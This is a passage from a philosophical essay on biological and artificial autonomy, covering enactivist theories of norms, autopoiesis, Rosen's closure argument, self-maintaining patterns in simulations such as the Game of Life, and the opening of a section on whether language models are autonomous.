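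On this account, the sacrifice of the queen went badly by the standards of the player's own way of playing chess. If such sacrifices kept failing, she would have to change that way of playing or lose it. This explanation doesn't refer to her survival, so it also applies to habits that damage the body. A smoker's habits can keep one another going for decades while they ruin her lungs.

The smoker also raises a difficulty for this view. If whatever sustains a habit is good by the habit's own standard, then so is another cigarette. But a smoker who wants to quit does not think it is good for *her* that her habit survives. An enactivist can say that her norms come from the whole network of her habits, which smoking may disrupt by leaving her too breathless to run or sing. This reply works only if smoking conflicts with enough of her other habits. Someone whose work, friendships and evenings all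 revolved around smoking might have a very stable network, and she could still reasonably want to be rid of it.

Some habits are not very precarious either. People who learned to ride a bicycle as children can usually still ride after years without practice, so the skill persists more like a dormant spore than an active cell.

For machines, though, sensorimotor autonomy removes a large obstacle. If all norms required metabolism, a robot made of steel and silicon could never have any unless it rebuilt its own body. If habits can ground norms, its body can be durable, as long as its patterns of behaviour are precarious. A robot might strengthen the connections that produce a movement each time it makes that movement, and let unused connections decay. Researchers have simulated such habits.

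A critic will object that an engineer could stop the robot's habits from decaying by changing one line of code, whereas nobody can stop a cell from decaying so easily. One could reply that a drug that prevented forgetting would not show that a person's earlier habits had never been precarious. On this view, precariousness depends on how the system works now. A follower of Jonas would still ask what a robot loses when a habit dies out but the machine is otherwise unharmed.

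### A circle or an arrow

Maturana held that purposes and errors belong to an observer's description, so he would have rejected talk of norms at both levels. Villalobos and Ward defend him on this point against Thompson and other enactivists, but they do not claim to have shown that he was right about life in general.

They contrast two attitudes to living things. The *naturalistic* attitude, which they attribute to autopoietic theory, treats life like any other natural phenomenon and therefore assumes that it has no goals, freedom or norms. The *existentialist* attitude, which they attribute to enactive theory, starts from human experience. People know from their own lives what it is to have purposes, and enactivists ask why anyone should assume that other living things lack them.

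Their main argument is that a closed loop of sensing and moving has no direction, just as a circle, unlike an arrow, does not begin, end or point anywhere. In their view, people see the organism as directed toward the environment because they are watching it from the environment.

In their view, Thompson's appeal to the bacterium's selective response to sugar does not help, because even a candle flame is selective. They grant that closure and selectivity might produce purposes together even if neither does so alone, but ask for an explanation of how.

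The argument is sound for closure, but Villalobos and Ward explicitly set aside adaptivity and sense-making, which an enactivist can use to answer them. A store of energy with a lower limit of zero is asymmetrical, because a fall brings the whole network closer to its end and a rise takes it further away. If the cell detects a fall and acts to reverse it, its activity has a direction that does not depend on an observer's perspective. On this account, closure determines which system is at stake, precariousness means that the system has to keep working to exist, and adaptivity makes some of that work a response to danger. The candle flame has no such response, and the thermostat responds only to changes that do not affect its own existence.

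A defender of Maturana can accept all of this as physics and still deny that it involves a purpose. The cell contains a mechanism that reverses falls in energy, and cells without one tend to die. Calling the fall "bad" does not add a cause to this description. Barrett, who is more interested in value, makes a related criticism. He says that adaptivity and agency clarify how self-production leads to sense-making, but leave it unclear whether enactive theory has restored genuine purposes to biology or found a more sophisticated way to explain why organisms seem to have them.

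Enactivists who follow Jonas answer by appealing to experience. A hungry person feels that food matters to her and does not need to infer it from her behaviour. She is a natural system, so at least one natural system has real concerns, and metabolism is a plausible place to look for their origin. This is a good reason to doubt that nature contains no purposes, but a weaker reason to attribute concerns to bacteria. A person has a nervous system, a language and a childhood as well as a metabolism, and she cannot tell from her experience which of these her concerns require.

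### Constitutive and dynamical accounts

The argument over purposes has so far been about what an agent is made of and how its parts depend on one another. In *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, Fulda calls theories of this kind organizational or constitutive, and counts Di Paolo, Thompson and Barandiaran among their defenders. He compares them with ecological or dynamical theories, which identify agents by how they behave across many possible situations.

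A cheetah chasing a gazelle will follow it whether it jumps left or right. This behaviour has *persistence*, because the cheetah keeps to its goal when disturbed, and *plasticity*, because it changes its route to reach that goal. An amoeba hunting other microbes behaves similarly, though it has none of the same machinery. On the dynamical account, a goal is a state that a system tends to reach with persistence and plasticity, by choosing among its possible responses according to what its surroundings offer.

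Fulda accepts that constitutive theories give agency a place in the physical world, but he raises two objections to them. The first is that knowing a bacterium's tumble helped maintain it tells us an effect of the tumble, but not what the bacterium would have done if tumbling had failed. An explanation by goals should tell us this. The second is that many goals have little to do with continued existence. An animal can miss an insect it tries to catch, or fail to cool itself slightly, without dying. Fulda says that constitutive theories wrongly treat success as all-or-nothing.

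Fulda's criticism is almost the same as Di Paolo's objection to autopoiesis, and adaptivity answers part of it. Missing one insect can count as a small failure because it brings the animal a little closer to starvation. Adaptivity also concerns what a system would do in other circumstances, since an adaptive animal that misses one insect will look for another. But the account still ties these goals to survival. Habits can explain the chess player's goals, but neither survival nor habit explains why Pacific salmon spawn. Spawning kills them, and they do it in only one season of their lives, so it is not a habit sustained by repetition.

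Dynamical theories easily account for salmon, which swim persistently upstream and find ways around obstacles. Their weakness is that they leave out the physical basis of agency. Fulda acknowledges that they define goals, repertoires and opportunities in terms of one another, and that they draw no strict line between agents and non-agents. A guided missile also corrects its course when its target turns. Fulda does not count the missile as an agent because its goal comes from its designers, but an observer could not learn that from the pattern of its flight.

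He proposes combining the theories in two stages, and compares agency to viscosity, a fluid's resistance to flowing. Honey, water and milk have different molecules, but physicists can describe how viscous each fluid is without referring to them, and then study how the molecules produce that viscosity. Biologists could likewise first identify agency by its dynamics, then use closure of constraints to explain how organisms realize it.

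The comparison with viscosity could help the case for artificial agents, since different materials can be viscous. Closure might then be how organisms happen to achieve agency, and a machine might achieve it in another way. Enactivists would reject that conclusion because they hold that a goal belongs to a system only if it arises from that system's own precarious organization.

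## The argument that designed agents are not autonomous

If a goal belongs to a system only when it arises from that system's own organization, a machine that gets its goals from engineers cannot be autonomous. The systems researchers Argyris Arnellos, Thomas Spyrou and John Darzentas reached this conclusion about the artificial agents of their time in a 2008 article in the journal Cybernetics and Human Knowing, which also published a critical commentary and their reply. Their earlier *Dynamic Interactions in Artificial Environments* (2004) had found the same fault, arguing that the dominant approaches to adaptive artificial systems worked well in particular domains but that none could produce a system that grounded its representations internally.

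### The argument step by step

The theory behind the verdict appears in the paper on naturalizing agency that Arnellos and colleagues published soon afterwards. One can use it to reconstruct the argument:

1. An agent is autonomous only if what it meets and does has meaning for the agent itself, and not just for an observer.
2. Things have meaning for an agent only if it has functions that emerge from its own organization and help to maintain it.
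3. In existing artificial agents, designers fix the functions, either directly or by choosing the criterion by which a program selects among candidates.
4. Existing artificial agents are therefore not autonomous.

Meaning, on this account, comes from the system's own evaluation of what it anticipated, as in interactivism.

The link between meaning and function comes from the philosopher John Collier, who held that meaning requires intentionality (directedness toward a goal or object), intentionality requires function, and function requires autonomy. Arnellos and colleagues add that a system needs meaning to maintain its autonomy, which makes the dependence circular.

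They also take from Collier a distinction between two kinds of closure. *Process closure* is much the same as operational closure. A system has *interaction closure* when the results of its interactions with its surroundings help maintain the processes that produce those interactions. A bacterium has both, since the sugar it swims to helps maintain the motor it swims with. A system with only process closure has merely *reactive* agency, meaning that it can respond to its surroundings but cannot keep developing new ways of responding. The three researchers reserve "genuine agency" for systems with both kinds of closure.

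This is why they reject the common engineering assumption that a builder can make an agent by connecting separate modules for perception, action and autonomy. If the theory is right, autonomy depends on how all the parts maintain one another, so an engineer can't add it as one more part.

### Symbolic, connectionist, embodied and evolved agents

The argument holds only if machines that work in very different ways share the same fault. Vernon, Metta and Sandini sort approaches to artificial cognition into a cognitivist class, which relies on symbolic representations, and an emergent class, which includes connectionist and dynamical systems.

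The argument applies most easily to symbolic programs. A program that plans deliveries applies rules to symbols for trucks and depots, and it neither gains nor loses anything when a parcel arrives. Arnellos and colleagues say that in such systems all functional change must come from outside. Some symbolic programs learn new rules, but a programmer has still decided what makes one rule better than another.

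Connectionist systems, or neural networks, adjust the strengths of their internal connections as they learn. Suppose a network learns to recognize handwritten digits from examples that people labelled. If someone swaps the labels for 3 and 8, the network will learn the wrong names just as well. Nobody wrote the connection strengths by hand, but people's labels determine what counts as an error.

In *How (Not) to Model Autonomous Behaviour*, Di Paolo and Iizuka (2007) credit embodied robots with robust behaviour that emerges when simple mechanisms interact with a body and an environment, but they say the goals are still the designer's. Froese and colleagues describe all current robots as "by constitution non-autonomous", a phrase from Varela, Maturana and Uribe (1974), because what a robot does doesn't affect whether it continues to exist as a unit.

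A robot that drives to a charger when its battery runs low is a partial exception. The charge powers the motors that took it there, so the robot has a small part of interaction closure. But charging doesn't make or repair the motors. If the robot misses the charger, someone can carry it there a month later and it will start as before.

In evolutionary robotics, experimenters don't design the controller directly, but they choose what counts as success. Di Paolo and Iizuka describe an experiment by Tuci, Quinn and Harvey in which a robot had to find a goal it could not see from a distance. A light stood near the goal in half the cases and far from it in the other half, so a robot could learn which arrangement it was in and use the light on later trials. When only finding the goal counted, the robots evolved a fixed strategy, such as always moving left, and succeeded half the time. The experimenters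 then gave extra credit in the early generations for approaching the light. After they withdrew the extra credit, robots evolved that could learn where the goal was.

The experiment supports the third premise, because the abilities the robots developed depended on what the experimenters rewarded. The more sophisticated behaviour also required more intervention, which counts against the hope that a designer can increase an agent's autonomy simply by doing less.

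Later work weakens the premise as a claim about all evolved agents. Nogueira, de Brito and colleagues (2019), in *Towards intrinsic autonomy through evolutionary computation*, evolved a virtual robot's behaviour without explicitly describing objectives or an evaluation measure. But omitting these is not enough to satisfy the second premise, because if a robot's behaviour does nothing to produce or maintain the robot itself, the robot still lacks functions of the required kind.

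### Whether the conclusion is only a definition

In *Emergence of Autonomy in Contemporary Artificial Agents*, the commentary on the original article, Gonzalez and Pessoa (2008) accept that existing artificial agents are not genuinely autonomous. But they object that this conclusion follows simply from the definitions and adds little to what researchers in robotics and artificial life had already said. If autonomy requires self-maintenance by definition, one can rule out a robot without looking at anything it does.

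Collier's circle strengthens the objection. To show that a robot has no functions of its own, in Collier's sense, one must already have shown that it is not autonomous. A theory can describe membranes and enzymes as depending on each other without being flawed, but premises that depend on each other cannot persuade someone who doubts them all.

The argument depends on facts as well as definitions, though. Its third premise is a claim about existing machines, which an engineer could make false. Definitions can also be informative. Zoologists who class whales as mammals, partly because they suckle their young, can also expect them to have lungs, warm blood and a four-chambered heart. The definition of autonomy would be similarly informative if self-maintenance reliably went with other abilities, such as learning from one's own errors or finding new goals. Fulda proposes a comparable standard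 for theories of agency, which should both locate agency among natural causes and show that it is indispensable to explanations.

Gonzalez and Pessoa also challenge defenders of what they call the theory of self-referential systems to say what would falsify it. The paper on naturalizing agency makes testable claims, although a definition cannot itself be falsified. One claim is that a system without interaction closure cannot keep reorganizing itself to deal with conditions new to it. A machine that did nothing to maintain itself but kept acquiring new abilities in surroundings its builders had not foreseen would be evidence against this claim. Defenders could reply that the machine was flexible but not genuinely autonomous, but then they could no longer use autonomy to explain that kind of flexibility.

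In their reply to the commentary, Arnellos, Spyrou and Darzentas argued that meaning needs *functional emergence*. In their theory, a function emerges when a system changes its own organization so that some process helps to maintain the system in a new way. In twentieth-century Britain, for example, birds called tits learned to peck through the foil caps of milk bottles and drink the cream. Pecking foil came to serve a function for the birds because it fed them, and no one had assigned that function. By contrast, when a cleaning robot learns a shorter route, the manufacturer has supplied the standard by which that route is better.

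This is a better defence than insisting on the definition, because it offers an explanation of how something can matter to a system without an interpreter. People can test that explanation against others, including the theory that functions come from natural selection. But the defence does not show that autonomy requires this kind of meaning, and someone with a looser definition would deny that it does.

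The commentary also raises the question of whether components not based on carbon could sustain life and autonomy. Nothing in the argument rules them out. Arnellos and colleagues discuss the boundary between a system and its surroundings at length, but say that its material basis "need not concern us" for their purposes. Barandiaran explains why chemistry is a good medium for autonomy. The shapes of molecules determine how they react, reactions can produce new kinds of molecule, and a molecule that speeds up the reactions leading to its own production becomes more common. These requirements are demanding, but carbon is not among them. Froese and his co-authors suggest treating the substrate as a separate dimension of autonomy, because some theorists insist on a real physical or chemical system while others would accept a simulated one.

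### Outside origin and present dependence

The premise about designers combines two facts about robots, that people made them and that people keep them running. Barandiaran mentions both in the footnote that cites Collier and Hooker's point about externally imposed constraints. In the same footnote, Barandiaran promises to discuss machines at the end of the paper, but the ending does not discuss them.

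A design that comes from outside the agent cannot be enough to exclude autonomy, because organisms do not design themselves either. A newly divided bacterium gets its genes, membrane and first enzymes from its parent, and it does not choose its sugar receptor. Designers have intentions and natural selection does not, but this difference does not exclude autonomy either. Sheepdogs still have their own hunger, although shepherds have bred them for herding over many generations.

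Di Paolo and Iizuka avoid this difficulty by combining two conditions. They say that if a designer has fully specified a system's identity, and the system cannot regenerate its own constitution through its actions, then it can follow only the laws in its design. A bacterium's genes limit what it can do, but they last only because the cell copies and repairs its DNA. A robot's program, by contrast, stays in its memory whether or not the robot does anything.

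The point about continued existence should also be narrowed to whether an agent rebuilds its own body, since living things need outside help too. A newborn baby would soon die if nobody fed her, but her own metabolism turns the milk into muscle and skin. When a technician replaces a robot's worn gear, the robot contributes nothing to the repair.

Giving a machine an internal source of goals does not change this. Di Paolo and Iizuka simulated an agent that moved left and right under falling shapes. It caught circles and avoided diamonds when an external signal was 0, and did the reverse when the signal was 1. The best agents succeeded more than 85% of the time. The researchers then replaced the signal with a small circuit that settled on one value or the other, depending on its own rhythm and on when a shape came into view. The agent now approached some circles and avoided others, behavior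 an observer might have called capricious.

Di Paolo and Iizuka deny that this agent is autonomous, because the added circuit could be in another room, controlling the agent remotely. But a person whose brain controlled her body by radio could still be autonomous, so distance can't be what matters. A better reason is that the circuit and the rest of the agent do not keep each other in existence. If someone deleted the circuit, the remaining network would persist unchanged and could follow an external signal again.

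### An exact copy of a bacterium

Suppose chemists could assemble a perfect copy of *Escherichia coli* from bottled chemicals. The copy swims toward sugar, repairs its membrane and divides, as the original does. If being designed ruled out autonomy, only the original would be autonomous, even though no one could tell the two cells apart by examining them.

Someone who accepts this result on the grounds that history matters would find it hard to say when autonomy began among the copy's descendants. An *E. coli* cell contains roughly three million protein molecules. After 22 divisions, the copy would have about 4.2 million descendants, averaging fewer than one of the original protein molecules each. At one division every 20 minutes, this would take less than seven and a half hours. The descendants would have made nearly all of their own material, yet their organization would still come from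 the chemists' design.

Arnellos and colleagues have another reason to count the copy as autonomous from the start. They rely on Bickhard's theory of function, under which the copy's membrane and motor have functions as soon as the copy exists, just as the heart does in Millikan's example of a lion that comes into being by chance.

The chemists' purpose would not change this either. If they had made the cell to test an antibiotic, their test would succeed when the cell died. The cell's assigned function would then conflict with its own maintenance, but it would not cancel the norms that the cell's metabolism gave it.

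The copied cell also shows how to interpret Collier and Hooker's point about constraints. The chemists determine everything about the cell's organization when they assemble it, but minutes later its own reactions are already replacing some of its parts. An agent's organization can therefore be completely determined from outside at the start, and the agent can still be autonomous afterwards. A robot's continued dependence on constraints that its activity does not renew is what counts against its autonomy.

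Barandiaran's account of self-organization includes a stricter condition. He says a pattern deserves the word "self" partly because nothing outside the system specifies it. The heat under a layer of water, for instance, supplies energy for Bénard cells but no plan. Di Paolo and Iizuka similarly advise designers to create the right conditions and let an autonomous identity form itself, and they see no contradiction in building an autonomous system this way. Their advice is sensible because no one can assemble a bacterium molecule by molecule. But an imaginary copy assembled that way would still maintain itself, even though its plan came from outside. Letting an identity form itself is therefore a practical route to autonomy, not a condition for it.

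A defender could say that the copy's autonomy does emerge, because it begins only when the cell's reactions start to sustain one another. That is a reasonable use of the word, but emergence in this sense no longer excludes design.

The third premise would be stronger if it were not about designers but were simply the claim that the functions of existing artificial agents do not help maintain the processes that perform them. This is true of the delivery program and the digit-recognizing network, but only partly true of the robot that recharges itself. Since Arnellos and colleagues hold that agency comes in degrees, they could grant that robot a little agency.

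Some critics would reject even the revised argument. Chanet and Eubelen (2019), in *Towards autonomous artificial agents*, use four real-life cases to argue that autonomy is not the same as behavioural self-maintenance or organizational closure, and can sometimes violate them. If they are right, a machine that fails to maintain itself lacks constitutive autonomy but might still be autonomous in some other way.

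## Whether a computer program could produce and maintain itself

A program whose processes helped to maintain one another would escape the argument against existing artificial agents. Programmers have written candidates since 1974, but three different claims about them are easy to confuse:

- A program can *simulate* a self-producing system, as a weather program simulates rain.
- A pattern inside a running program can *be* a self-producing system in its own digital domain, with symbols as its components instead of molecules.
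- The physical computer that runs the program can be a self-producing system.

Few people deny that programs can simulate self-production, though some deny that a simulation of an organism could ever be complete. There is more disagreement about whether digital patterns can actually produce and maintain themselves. The claim that a physical computer could do so is the most demanding, because its circuits and electric charge would have to produce and maintain one another, as membranes and enzymes do in a cell.

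### A membrane on a grid

The simulation that Varela and colleagues published to illustrate autopoiesis takes place on a square grid. At the start, one or a few squares hold a *catalyst* and the rest hold *substrate*. The article describes three kinds of interaction:

- A catalyst turns two neighbouring particles of substrate into one *link*.
- Links bond into chains, and a chain can close into a ring.
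- Any link, bonded or free, can decay back into substrate.

The particles move at random, except for bonded links, which stay where they are. Substrate can pass through a chain of bonded links, but catalysts and free links cannot. If a ring closes around a catalyst, substrate drifts in and the catalyst turns it into new links. These stay inside until one reaches a gap in the ring and fills it. The ring therefore holds in place the catalyst that makes its replacement links. In the published printouts, a ring forms from loose particles, and new links replace those that decay.

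A ring needs about ten links to have any space inside, and it is viable only if each link's chance of decaying is below about 1% per step. At 1%, a ring of ten links would lose one every ten steps on average, and a ring of 40 would lose one every two and a half steps. A catalyst makes at most one link per step, and that link must still drift to the gap, so large rings fail even though no instruction in the program sets a maximum size.

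The published rules were incomplete. McMullin (1997) reviewed the algorithm in order to program it again and found significant discrepancies between it and the printed results. McMullin and Varela then examined unpublished source code for an early version and identified a missing rule, *chain-based bond inhibition*, which stops free links from bonding while they are beside an unbroken stretch of chain. Without this rule, new links bond to one another inside the ring and stop moving, so too few remain to repair gaps. The ring's self-maintenance therefore did not emerge from the three published interactions alone. Its dependence on another rule does not make it any less real, since cells also depend on exactly how their molecules interact.

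The catalyst raises a more serious problem, because nothing in the model produces it, whereas a cell makes its own enzymes. The 1974 article ends with a six-step test for autopoiesis, whose last step allows such a component if it is permanent and necessary for making the others. This exception is broad enough that one could also use it to count a computer's processor as a permanent component of whatever it runs. Von Kamp (2002), in *Self-reproducing entities in an artificial chemistry*, concluded that the rings in the original model were not autopoietic but those in his extended version, which can also reproduce, were.

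Some simulations contain even less of what they describe. *Enaction-Based Artificial Intelligence* (De Loor, Manac'h and Tisseau, 2009) discusses models that use equations to track the concentrations of a cell's components. In one of these, the modeller fixes the membrane's position in advance. Such a program might predict when a cell will die, but no boundary forms or breaks in it, so unlike the grid model, it contains no candidate for a digital individual.

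### The glider as an individual

A self-maintaining pattern can also arise under rules that don't involve catalysts or links. Since *Autopoiesis and cognition in the game of life*, Randall Beer has analysed the glider in Conway's Game of Life as a minimal self-producing individual. His *An Investigation into the Origin of Autopoiesis* examines how gliders arise from random starting states, without being placed on the grid, and how they persist and disintegrate.

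Nothing in the Game of Life wears out with age, but a living cell dies at the next step unless two or three of its neighbours are alive. Beer therefore treats staying alive as a process that other cells must support. Coming alive, dying and staying dead also count as processes. In *Deriving The Intrinsic Viability Constraint of an Emergent Individual from First Principles*, Beer, McShaffrey and Gaul map all the processes that can occur in a glider and link two processes wherever the product of one helps to enable the other. The map has 352 processes and 5,912 links. Thirty-two processes enable no others, because they involve "waste" that the glider sheds as it moves. The remaining 320 form the closed network.

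This network gives the glider limits that no one wrote into the program. In many simulations, the programmer decides that a creature dies when some quantity, such as its stored energy, reaches zero. Beer and colleagues call this an *extrinsic* viability constraint. A glider's constraint is *intrinsic*, because the glider ends when its cells and their surroundings no longer produce another glider.

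To find the limits, the researchers considered every possible state of 78 cells, enough to hold a glider and the surroundings that affect its next step. About 1.4 × 10¹⁷ of these states have a glider at the centre, and the glider survives the next step in about 1.8 × 10¹⁴ of them. If all the states with a glider were equally likely, it would survive about once in 786 cases, although on an otherwise empty grid it would continue forever.

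*The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life* identifies which disturbances destroy a glider and which it survives, and maps how the glider reacts to each one it survives. But a glider lacks adaptivity because it does nothing to move away from the limits of what it can survive, so it is at most a digital counterpart of Di Paolo's unresponsive cell.

### Rosen's argument

The theoretical biologist Robert Rosen argued in *Life Itself* (1991) that no program could capture everything about an organism. He used Aristotle's term *efficient cause* for whatever makes or transforms something, as an enzyme transforms sugar. Enzymes deteriorate, so something must make new ones, and whatever makes them must itself be made. A factory relies on outside companies to build its machines. Rosen held that an organism takes in food and energy from outside but produces all its own efficient causes, so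 the chain of production closes within it. He called this *closure to efficient causation*.

In Rosen's mathematical version, metabolism is a function f that turns materials in a set A into products in a set B. A repair process Φ uses the products to make new copies of f. Something must also make Φ, but adding another maker would only raise the same question about that maker. Rosen used a product b that the system already contains. Suppose that each possible repair process would turn b into a different metabolism. Then b and f together specify Φ, so nothing outside the system has to. This condition is demanding, and a chemist could object that specifying Φ is not the same as making it.

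Rosen's conclusion about computers requires further premises. In outline, the argument is:

1. An organism is closed to efficient causation.
2. A machine, in Rosen's sense, is a system whose models can all run on a computer.
3. A machine has a complete model, which one can build by adding together models of its separate parts.
4. In a model built that way, the chain of efficient causes cannot close.
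5. An organism is therefore not a machine, and it has at least one model that no computer can run.

The dispute has mainly concerned the premises about machines. Dominique Chu and Weng Kin Ho concluded in 2006 that some of Rosen's central concepts were poorly defined and that his proof was wrong. The mathematical biologist A. H. Louie, a former student of Rosen's, defended the proof in 2007.

In 2009, Matteo Mossio, Giuseppe Longo and John Stewart offered a counterexample by expressing closure to efficient causation in lambda calculus, a notation for computable functions in which functions can take other functions as inputs and return them as outputs. A circular definition can still be computable. The equation x = x/2 + 1, for example, defines x in terms of itself but has the solution 2, and lambda calculus has a general method for solving equations in which a function refers to itself. The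 three researchers did not claim to have captured everything about life, and they allowed that a richer definition might create obstacles to computation.

Jaeger (2023) still finds the case for incompleteness convincing in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*. He attributes incompleteness to the "collectively impredicative" nature of organisms, which roughly means that their parts cannot be defined without referring to the whole. A computer can handle many definitions of this kind. For example, "the tallest player in the team" refers to the whole team, but a computer can find that player by comparing heights. A defender of Rosen can answer that the players exist before anyone compares them, whereas each part of a cell exists only because other parts produce it. This difference is real, but the defender must still show that it makes some model uncomputable and not just circular.

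Even a sound version of Rosen's argument would show only that programs cannot completely model organisms. A glider is not a model of an organism, so it could be a self-maintaining individual whether or not anyone can write a complete simulation of a bacterium. Likewise, expressing closure in computable form does not show that a computer running the program is itself closed.

López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, build on Rosen's idea of closure but are less opposed than he was to computational descriptions. They define autonomy as a system's regeneration of the constraints that constitute it, while matter passes through. Each constraint acts, decays and is regenerated on its own timescale. Timeless diagrams of closure leave out these timescales, so López-Díaz and Gershenson redescribe such systems as networks of probabilities that change with the system's history. They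 also warn that a diagram of closure does not show that a physical system realizes it. That requires evidence about the system's materials, its timing and the effects of intervening on it.

### Software that would have to make its hardware

Jaeger's own case against artificial agents relies more on how computers are built. He grants that a program could imitate self-production. Some programs, called *rewrite systems*, can change their own rules, and he sees no reason, at first sight, why they could not reproduce the circular dynamics of a cell. He adds that no AI method then in use, including language models, worked this way.

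Jaeger distinguishes two kinds of complexity. A process is *computationally* complex if no one can predict its result without going through the steps, as with weak emergence. Organisms are *organizationally* complex because their constraints produce further constraints that keep the organism going. He says that a program can surprise people even though its instructions and computing environment stay fixed, whereas an organism keeps rebuilding the conditions it operates under.

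A self-rewriting program is hard to place on either side of this distinction. Its instructions change, and only the rules for carrying them out stay fixed. The laws of chemistry also stay fixed while a cell replaces its enzymes, so having fixed basic rules cannot disqualify the program. Jaeger could reply that physical laws do not fully determine which constraints an organism builds. But the rules of a rewrite system do not fully determine which expressions it produces either, because the results also depend on the starting expressions.

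His argument about hardware is stronger. A cell uses its DNA to make enzymes, and it needs those enzymes to read and copy the DNA. The enzymes work only after they fold into the right shape, and the DNA does not encode this folding, which depends on conditions that the entire cell maintains. The cell's software and hardware, if one can call them that, therefore produce each other. Engineers design computers to keep the two separate, so that a chip can run any program and a program can run on many chips.

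Jaeger concludes that a program would have to generate its own hardware, according to its own goals, to be embodied as a cell is. This would require a new kind of computing and materials much more flexible than those engineers have now. The closest devices he mentions include field-programmable gate arrays, which are chips with circuits that software can reconfigure. But the software can change the connections only within limits the manufacturer set, and it cannot make a new transistor.

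This is a good argument that today's computers are not self-producing, but it has less force against digital patterns. In the 1974 model, the links and the catalyst act on one another within the grid. The ring is not software that the links run, and it doesn't need to make a processor to replace its own parts. A follower of Jaeger would deny that anything within the grid acts at all, because the physical processor carries out every step.

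Jaeger also argues that algorithms are confined to a *small world*, in which the program and its data define everything that can occur, while organisms must find out what matters in a world they cannot fully describe. For example, a ring on the grid will never meet a new kind of particle. Engineers can connect a program to cameras and motors, but he points out that people provide those interfaces, whereas an organism grows its own sense organs. This limits how much a digital individual could do on its own, but it doesn't show that the individual cannot maintain itself in a simple world.

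### Whether the material matters

The 1974 article supports the view that a computer program could produce itself. Varela and colleagues wrote that systems with different components can have the same organization, provided the components have suitable properties. They said that physical space could be replaced with "any space" and molecules with other entities, and that the ring met their definition in its own universe. Varela later denied that anything computational could be autopoietic, but that conclusion requires a premise that is not in the original definition.

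Functionalists hold that life and mind depend on how a system's parts affect one another, so anything with the right pattern of effects would be alive or have a mind. *Is Metabolism Necessary?* compares this view with Wiener's decision to make cybernetics about information rather than energy. The paper opposes extending the view to life. It holds that metabolism, in the strongest sense it considers, allows for artificial life made by biochemistry but not for life in a program.

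The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad makes this objection in a passage reproduced in *Notes from the Editor*, where he says that a computational model can no more be alive "than a virtual forest fire can be hot". The model matches a living thing only formally, and only through someone's interpretation. But a game of chess played inside a computer is a real game of chess, because the rules specify how the pieces relate and not what they are made of. If self-production is like chess in this respect, the ring does produce itself, and if it is like fire, the ring only represents something that does.

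Autopoiesis is defined by relations, as chess is, but a cell's membrane also physically holds its contents together. Two links that are neighbours on the simulated grid may be far apart on the memory chip, and the ring does not physically enclose the charge that stores the catalyst. Still, interpreting the program as a ring that repairs itself is not arbitrary, because deleting the catalyst from memory stops the repair whether or not anyone is looking at a picture of the grid.

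Von Kamp quotes two replies from the theoretical biologist Howard Pattee. The first is that a simulation does not become the real thing by becoming more lifelike, and the second is that whether a computer can realize life depends on how much abstraction people will accept in a realization. The second reply also applies to opponents of digital life, who must explain why the matter that functionalists leave out is essential. For constitutive autonomy, the best candidate explanation is that a system must use energy and matter to keep existing.

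In *Enactive autonomy in computational systems* (2018), Mario Villalobos and Joe Dewhurst defend the computational side without relying on simulated cells. They consider a physical *Turing machine*, a device with a head that reads and writes symbols on a tape. What the head writes affects what it later reads, which affects what it does next. The machine's structure determines how it responds, as Maturana said of living things. They conclude that the machine meets two criteria of classical enactivism, operational closure and structural determinism, and suggest that someone could design one that is also precarious.

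The example shows that computing is compatible with closure if closure means a loop of effects. It does not meet the stricter requirement that processes depend on one another for their existence. The head does not make the tape, and each would continue to exist without the other, like the thermostat's switch and boiler. An enactivist can therefore accept the example and still deny that the machine is autonomous. The suggestion about a precarious machine matters more.

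In *Proto-Cognitive Bases of Agency*, a preprint that had not been peer reviewed, Rodriguez Vergara and Husbands (2025) treat autonomy as a property that systems can have without being alive or having minds. They call a system self-determining when it influences its own next state more than its environment does, and they illustrate this with the Game of Life. They consider self-determination necessary but not sufficient for agency. Their view allows digital patterns to be autonomous in this limited sense without implying that anything matters to them.

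### Precariousness on borrowed hardware

Beer and Di Paolo (2023), in *The theoretical foundations of enaction*, distinguish systemic, processual and thermodynamic fragility and illustrate each with a glider from Conway's Game of Life. Systemic fragility requires an individual to emerge from a medium into which it can dissolve. A glider meets this requirement because it can break up into ordinary cells. Its processes are also fragile, since a living cell dies without the right number of living neighbours. But the game has no energy of its own, so thermodynamic fragility there can only be analogous to an organism's need for fuel.

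The ring in the 1974 model is precarious within the grid too. If someone removes the catalyst, the links will decay even if the computer is maintained from outside and works perfectly, just as a plant whose roots fail will die even in steady sunlight. The ring's precariousness looks artificial because a programmer chose the decay rate. If the programmer set it to zero, the links would last as long as the program ran.

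A different design would make the decay physical rather than programmed. A computer's memory stores data as electric charge, which leaks, so a circuit renews it, typically at least once every 64 milliseconds. Suppose an engineer removed this circuit and had the running program renew the charge by rewriting each row of memory in turn. If the program got stuck on another task for too long, its instructions would start to fade, including the instructions for renewing memory. In this design, the program's activity would maintain the pattern of charge that makes that activity possible.

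The program could also respond to danger. Memory cells leak charge faster when a chip is hot, so the program might count errors in its memory and rewrite the rows more often as the count rose. That would be close to adaptivity. The program would still need electricity and transistors from outside, but that need does not by itself rule out autonomy.

Jaeger objects that an algorithm does not spend energy to persist and that people can store, erase and reload it. The imagined program does use energy to keep its pattern going, although its power supply does not depend on what it does. The possibility of storage does not settle whether the program is autonomous. Varela and colleagues said that if all the processes in their model stopped with the ring in place, the result would be a crystal, not an autopoietic unit. By the same reasoning, a stored file is not autonomous, but the program could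 still be while it runs. Biologists can also keep bacteria frozen for years and revive them, but an active bacterium will still starve without food, even if it has a frozen twin.

The transistors are a harder problem for the program. They do the work that enzymes do in a cell, but they would remain intact and could run another program if the pattern faded, so only the pattern is precarious. A theorist who accepts that habits can have their own norms in a robot with a durable body cannot dismiss the program just because its hardware is durable. But Jonas ties an organism's concerns to its need to keep exchanging matter, so a follower of his would say that the program lacks such concerns because its activity replaces none of the material it is made of.

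## Whether language models and reinforcement-learning agents are autonomous

The imagined program that renews its own memory would do some work to stay in existence. Today's language models and reinforcement-learning agents usually do no such work, although they can plan, hold conversations and carry out long tasks. Theories of autonomy disagree about what this implies, partly because it is unclear which part of such a system would be the agent.

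### From predicting words to carrying out tasks

A *large language model* is a neural network that assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next in a text. During training, a program compares these probabilities with the token that the text actually contains and calculates a *loss*:

L = −ln p

Here p is the probability that the model gave to the actual token. If the text is "Elephants don't play chess" and the model gave "chess" a probability of 0.01, the loss is about 4.6. At a probability of 0.5, it would be about 0.7. The program then slightly adjusts the model's *weights*, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to reduce the loss. If the text had contained "poker" instead of "chess", the same procedure would have raised the probability of "poker".

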